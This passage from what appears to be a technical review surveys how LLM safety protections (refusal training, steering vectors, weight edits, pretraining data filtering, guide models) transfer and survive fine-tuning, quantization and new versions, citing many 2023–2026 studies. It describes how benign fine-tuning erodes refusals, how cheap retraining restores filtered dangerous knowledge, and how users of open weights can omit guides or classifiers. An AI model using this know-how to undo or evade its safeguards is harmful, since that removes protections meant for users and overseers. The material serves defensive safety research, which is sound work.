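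Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours affected 67 behaviours in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect. In all three models, steering tended to make replies either more elaborate or more terse, and this pattern explained about 64% of the variation. A developer could reasonably expect the same pattern in a new model. Safety behaviours were less predictable, because their place in the overall pattern differed substantially between Gemma and Qwen.

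Comparing the directions of two steering vectors is a poor substitute for testing their side effects. Two vectors often have different effects on each other's target behaviours, which cosine similarity cannot capture because it is the same in either order. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction also failed to predict how much it would change refusal, so a vector that looks unrelated to safety may still make the model less safe.

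Ong and colleagues did better by modelling how a change at one layer spreads to later layers. Their method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68–78% of the cases it flagged as major. It needs the target model's activations but no steered replies. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for sparse autoencoder features in four models. The procedure for choosing features with few side effects worked to some extent in all four, but the most useful warning signs differed between models.

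The source model's side effects can therefore help a developer decide what to test first, but they cannot replace tests on the target model. Every transfer needs a new check for over-refusal, and the table lists what else to test.

| What moves | What may come with it | What else to test in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Safety dataset | Biased labels and text that suits another model | Dialects, text about minority groups, and multi-step reasoning |
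| Weight difference | Gaps in the source's training | General knowledge, reasoning and the target's specialist tasks |
| Steering vector | Effects on other behaviours, plus translation errors | Social behaviour, bias, morality, political answers, facts and other languages |
| Guide model | The guide's biases and mistakes | Dialects, fluency and relevance, for each pairing of guide and target |

The reasoning tests should let the model reason at its normal length. SteeringSafety found that steering changed reasoning scores by less than 2%, but it limited replies to 64 tokens and told models to answer immediately. A steering vector could barely change those short-answer scores and still disrupt a long mathematical solution.

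The tests also have to be large enough to detect small losses. For a model that answers 90% of questions correctly, the difference between two separate runs of 200 questions each has a standard error of about 3 points, so a 2-point loss would be indistinguishable from noise. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes about 1,800 questions per run, though fewer may be enough if the developer asks the same questions before and after the change and compares the answers one by one.

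## Which protections survive later changes to the model?

No protection survives every later change. Further fine-tuning often weakens refusals learned in training. Knowledge that developers filtered out of the pretraining data stays missing through ordinary fine-tuning, but in the models tested, deliberate retraining can restore it for less than $100. Steering mostly survives compression. Changes to a target model don't affect a separate guide model, but anyone who runs an open model can leave the guide out.

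The later changes are further fine-tuning, compression (storing each weight with fewer bits), and replacement by a new version. All three are routine. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that other people had derived from four small open models.

### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that training on harmless, widely used datasets can unintentionally make a model less safe. Newer models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using only harmless data. They made 138 fine-tuned versions and gave each one 288 harmful requests. Compliance with these requests rose by at least 10 percentage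 points in 84 of the versions.

Fine-tuning on broad instruction-following data usually weakened refusal, while fine-tuning on mathematics problems or medical questions usually did not. The one clear exception was OLMo-2-13B, where mathematics training raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points. Versions of one model trained on the same data with different random seeds typically differed by 5 points, and in one case by 26, so a safety test of one fine-tuned version is only a limited guide to how another will behave.

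Fine-tuning on narrow business data can also weaken refusals. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* reports that training chat models on 5,000 real customer-support messages about bookings cut their average rate of strong refusals from 42.6% to single digits.

Cao and colleagues also looked for the cause. They trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless requests using the original models' activations, then applied the same classifiers, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. They measured how far apart the two kinds of request scored:

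d′ = (average score on harmful requests − average score on harmless requests) / standard deviation of the scores

Every fine-tuned version kept at least 97% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the reply begins, versions with weakened refusal kept a median of only 38%, compared with 87% for the others. Fine-tuning changes activations at that position in general, and a classifier for request length also got worse there. But the loss of separation followed the rise in compliance much more closely than the length classifier's decline did.

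This fits Weng and colleagues' finding that models can already detect harm before safety training, which mostly connects that detection to the first words of a refusal. Fine-tuning seems to weaken the connection but leave the detection intact. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues for a similar account on theoretical grounds, and suggests that it explains why safety is easy to lose and easy to recover. However, the classifiers show only what information the activations contain, not whether the model uses it.

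If the account is right, a detector that reads activations at the end of the request should keep working after the model stops refusing. The original classifiers were still at least 97.7% accurate at that position in every fine-tuned version, with no adjustment. A developer could use such a detector to trigger conditional steering.

### What repairs recover

Most repair methods come with their own tests, which makes the methods hard to compare. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) released SafeTune, software that applies many repair methods to the same fine-tuned models and scores the results the same way. They fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on up to five kinds of harmless data, giving 16 combinations. The average refusal rate across seven sets of harmful requests fell in 15 of the 16 combinations.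 Training on code lowered the rate by 0.3 points in Qwen3-4B and by 64.5 points in Llama-3.2-3B.

The table shows this refusal rate, in percent, before and after three kinds of repair. The first adds a safety weight difference. The second starts again from the original model and repeats the fine-tuning, while limiting updates that conflict with safety. The third, called unlearning, trains the finished model not to give harmful answers.

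| Model and fine-tuning data | Original | After fine-tuning | Weight difference | Constrained retraining | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3 | 77.5 | 96.7 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3 | 51.9 | 72.8 | 93.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3 | 51.1 | 71.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1 | 13.6 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 99.1 |

In the three cases with serious damage, applying the weight difference recovered 68–84% of the lost refusals. This takes seconds but requires the original model and an aligned reference model. Constrained retraining did better, but it takes hours and requires the fine-tuning data. Nine of the 12 repaired models refused more often than the original. The average covers only harmful requests, so it doesn't measure how much of that increase is over-refusal.

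These are also some of the best methods in the library. Several other forms of constrained retraining barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning, and one repair reduced a model's score on school mathematics to zero. Each figure comes from a single run.

The strength at which a repair is applied matters as much as the choice of method. Seth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors, which lowered its refusal rate on HarmBench from 87.0% to 57.5%. The best repair, which merges in a safe model layer by layer, raised the rate to 72.0%, recovering about half of the loss, and did not reduce accuracy on medical questions. Adding a weight difference at full strength lowered refusal to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%, which is worse than guessing among four options.

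General safety tests can also miss what fine-tuning has changed. A model trained on 1,035 loan decisions still refused 87.5% of ordinary harmful requests, down from 91.5%. But on prompts about unfair lending, the share of replies that used traits such as sex or religion to justify decisions rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. Repair and steering together raised ordinary refusals to 97.5%, above the original rate, so the model would have looked fully repaired on the general test, but 83.3% of the lending replies still contained biased justifications. All the lending percentages are multiples of 1/24, so the lending test may have had only 24 prompts.

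Seth and colleagues do not establish whether a repair lasts through another round of fine-tuning. If the repaired refusals depend on the same fragile connection as the original ones, developers will probably have to repeat the repair after every update.

### Leaving dangerous topics out of pretraining

Fine-tuning can quickly bring back a harmful answer if the model has already learned it. Developers can avoid this by keeping the information out of the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology related to biological weapons, using harmless questions that require related knowledge.

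Their filter first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list. The strict version removes every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining data. The milder version, used in the last stage of training, removes only the flagged documents that a small classifier labels as relevant. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, and saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the models trained on filtered data.

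The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on 305 million tokens of related text, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within several hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its activations on dangerous topics.

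Filtering does not help when someone supplies the missing information, for example through a search tool, because the model can still read and use it. Circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using supplied information, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination of methods withstood both retraining and supplied information together.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that overcoming resistance to 305 million tokens takes less than $100 of computing, provided the attacker has suitable data and the skill to use it. They also filtered viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Retraining restored the lost performance at every model size, and cost $47 to $79 at 3 billion parameters. The cost grew with model size, but computing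 is a minor obstacle for models this small.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) makes the missing knowledge harder to restore by removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. In a model with 1.8 billion parameters, reversing token filtering took 13 times as many training tokens as reversing a standard unlearning method, while reversing document filtering took 1.5 times as many.

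The other method uses the removed documents as examples of what the model should not learn. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from the training data, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous topic. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

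| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.47 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 1.58 | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 2.09 | 20.4 |

The advantage grows quickly with size, but the absolute amounts are tiny. At 6 operations per parameter and token, training the largest model on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, which one modern GPU can do in less than a minute. The test may also be easy for the attacker, since some of the early improvement probably comes from learning how medical papers are written. On medical questions, the largest suppressed model was still behind the filtered one after a much longer attack. Suppression also somewhat worsened performance on biology, the subject closest to medicine, but hardly affected performance on general text.

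A developer can reuse the word list, the classifier and the filtered documents for any number of models, but only models trained from scratch benefit. Filtering is better at keeping out knowledge than at preventing behaviour. A developer can leave out technical papers on a dangerous subject, but a model that has learned ordinary language can still write an insult. To encourage a behaviour, developers can add examples of it early in training. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that what a 135-million-parameter model learned in post-training lasted better when the post-training data had already appeared in pretraining.

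### When an edit stays but its effect fades

Writing a steering vector into the weights makes it part of every copy of the model. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether such an edit still works after fine-tuning. One experiment made five models answer more briefly. If d is the direction for brevity, scaled to length 1, and W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream, the edit is

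W′ = W + a d dᵀW

where a sets the strength. It amplifies whatever the matrix already writes along d.

The prompts invited long explanations but asked for a brief summary. The edit shortened the average reply from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. Glass and colleagues then fine-tuned all the weights on a general instruction dataset and calculated how much of the effect survived:

share preserved = (original length − length after fine-tuning) / (original length − length after the edit)

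| Model | Original | After the edit | After fine-tuning | Share preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 0.29 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −0.03 |

On average, 73% of the effect survived, but no model was close to that average. The three Llama models kept all of it, Qwen lost most and SOLAR lost everything. Qwen's replies were already short, so a change of 10 tokens has a large effect on its score. The Llama models' scores above 1 suggest that fine-tuning may itself have shortened their replies. Ruling that out would require the length of replies from unedited models after the same fine-tuning, but the researchers report that control only for a separate test with reinforcement learning. In that test, the edit kept its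 full effect, and the edited models' replies averaged 59.4 tokens, compared with 95.9 for unedited models with the same training.

Steering aimed at refusal was less durable than brevity under supervised fine-tuning.

In the brevity experiment, supervised fine-tuning undid at most 0.1% of the edit's change along the steering direction in any model, so a reversal of the edit does not explain why SOLAR's replies grew longer.

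A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's tendency to end its reply is scored as the weighted sum of two units, each with an activation of 1, and the weights are (1, 0). The edit changes the weights to (3, 0), so the score rises from 1 to 3 and replies become shorter. Fine-tuning then changes the weights to (3, −2). The score returns to 1 and replies are long again, although the edited weight is still 3. The edit, (2, 0), and the fine-tuning change, (0, −2), are perpendicular, so fine-tuning has undone none of the edit.

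Glass and colleagues did not identify which parts of the real networks compensate. But a developer cannot confirm that a protection still works just by checking that the edit is still in the weights. ROSI, Steer2Edit and DINM also store safety changes in the weights, so their effects could fade in the same way.

A developer who stores the vector outside the weights can extract a new one after each round of fine-tuning. This works only if the model still has a usable direction to extract. Abu Shairah and colleagues' Dolphin models lacked one without a system prompt.

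### Compression to fewer bits

Quantisation compresses a model by rounding each weight to one of a small set of values. Developers often store weights in 16 bits. At 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values within its group, and a 70-billion-parameter model shrinks from 140 gigabytes to about 35. The rounding slightly changes every activation, so it could in principle spoil a steering vector.

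Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, found that quantization changes steering directions very little. They extracted vectors for sentiment and reply length at each precision from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The cosine similarity with the vectors from the unquantized models was 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 at 4 bits. The lowest value corresponds to an angle of about 19 degrees.

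When steering had the same effect on sentiment, it reduced mathematical accuracy by practically the same amount in the 8-bit models as in the original models. At 4 bits the average difference was also small, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out a meaningful one.

Each compressed model used its own new vector, so these results don't show that an old vector still works. Makarov (2026) tested this in *One Vector or Many?* by fitting steering against toxic language on two full-precision models, each with about 2 billion parameters, and applying it to compressed copies. The most effective version pushes each token in a direction that depends on which groups of example activations it resembles. At the highest strength, it removed 88–92% of the compressed models' toxicity. At 4 bits, refitting on the compressed model made no significant difference for either this version or an ordinary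 steering vector.

Steering at the highest strength raised perplexity on harmless prompts by 23–37%. The measured effect on toxicity may also be overstated, because the main toxicity classifier was trained on the same kind of comments as the steering. Neither study steered refusal, although Makarov cites earlier work in which a refusal direction stayed nearly parallel to the original after 8-bit compression.

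Compression can harm the model more than it harms the steering. In Bhandari and Wade's tests, Mistral-7B without steering solved 54.5% of school mathematics problems at full precision and 36.5% at 4 bits. Makarov found that 4-bit compression made the unsteered Granite model more toxic.

Quantization can shift trained behaviour too, especially when it leaves very few bits per weight. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) tested three models on questions designed to reveal stereotypes. At 3 bits, the models gave stereotyped answers to between 6% and 21% of the questions that had shown no bias at full precision. The effect on refusal is less predictable. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can weaken or strengthen it. Developers therefore need to test the compressed model they will release, because results from the full-precision version may not apply.

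### Replacement by a new version

A new version has new weights, so anything stored only in the old ones is lost. The developer can train on the same safety data again, and can also add the old weight difference if the two versions are close enough, as Lin and colleagues showed with their checkpoints. Steering vectors and edits written into the weights usually have to be rebuilt or translated for the new version.

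A model trained on filtered data can still learn what the filter kept out if the developer makes a new version by continuing to train the old weights on unfiltered text. To prevent this, the developer has to filter all the later data too, including data bought from other companies.

A guide model can stay unchanged if the new version of the model keeps the same vocabulary. With AlignBeam, the guide can work even if the vocabulary changes.

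### Easy to attach, easy to leave out

A guide is a separate network with its own weights, so fine-tuning or compressing the target does not alter it. The guide's effect can still change, because the final probabilities depend on both models. In the earlier pipe-bomb example, the guides raised the probability of "Sorry" from 0.3 to 0.69. Suppose fine-tuning changes the target's own probabilities of "Sure", "Sorry" and "Well" to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The same guides at the same strength now raise "Sorry" to only 0.23. Doubling their strength raises it to 0.62. The developer therefore has to adjust the guides' strength but doesn't have to retrain them.

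Guides may be well suited to repairing this kind of damage. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the change in activations appeared just before the reply. A guide can intervene at that point, and the first few tokens of the reply largely determine whether the model refuses. This is consistent with AlignBeam's success with direct harmful requests in models fine-tuned for medicine, finance and mathematics.

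The guide stays intact only if nobody fine-tunes it too. Companies sometimes adapt their safety classifiers to a specialist field along with the main model. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala et al., 2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data could reduce such a classifier's refusal rate to zero. The paper's repair method restored the rate to 75% in one classifier, Granite Guardian.

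A guide is separate from the target model, which protects it from changes to the target but also makes it easy to omit. A company that runs a model on its own servers controls the decoding software, so customers who exchange only text with the model cannot switch the guide off. Once the company publishes the weights, other people can run the model with their own software. As Maiwald and colleagues point out, they can remove safety classifiers placed around a model. They can also omit a guide, or a steering vector applied during use, by never loading it. Many users with no harmful purpose have reason to leave a guide out, because it usually slows replies.

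When developers filter a model's pretraining data, every copy of the model lacks the filtered knowledge, and restoring it takes data, skill and some money. Developers cannot add such a filter to a model that already exists. Trained refusals and weight edits also come with every copy, but a user can weaken them unintentionally through ordinary fine-tuning.

A developer could make a guide's effect harder to omit by training the target model on replies the target wrote with the guide's help. The published weights would then include the protection, and the target would reply as fast as it does without the guide. But this would be ordinary refusal training, equally vulnerable to later fine-tuning, and the developer would have to repeat it for every new model.
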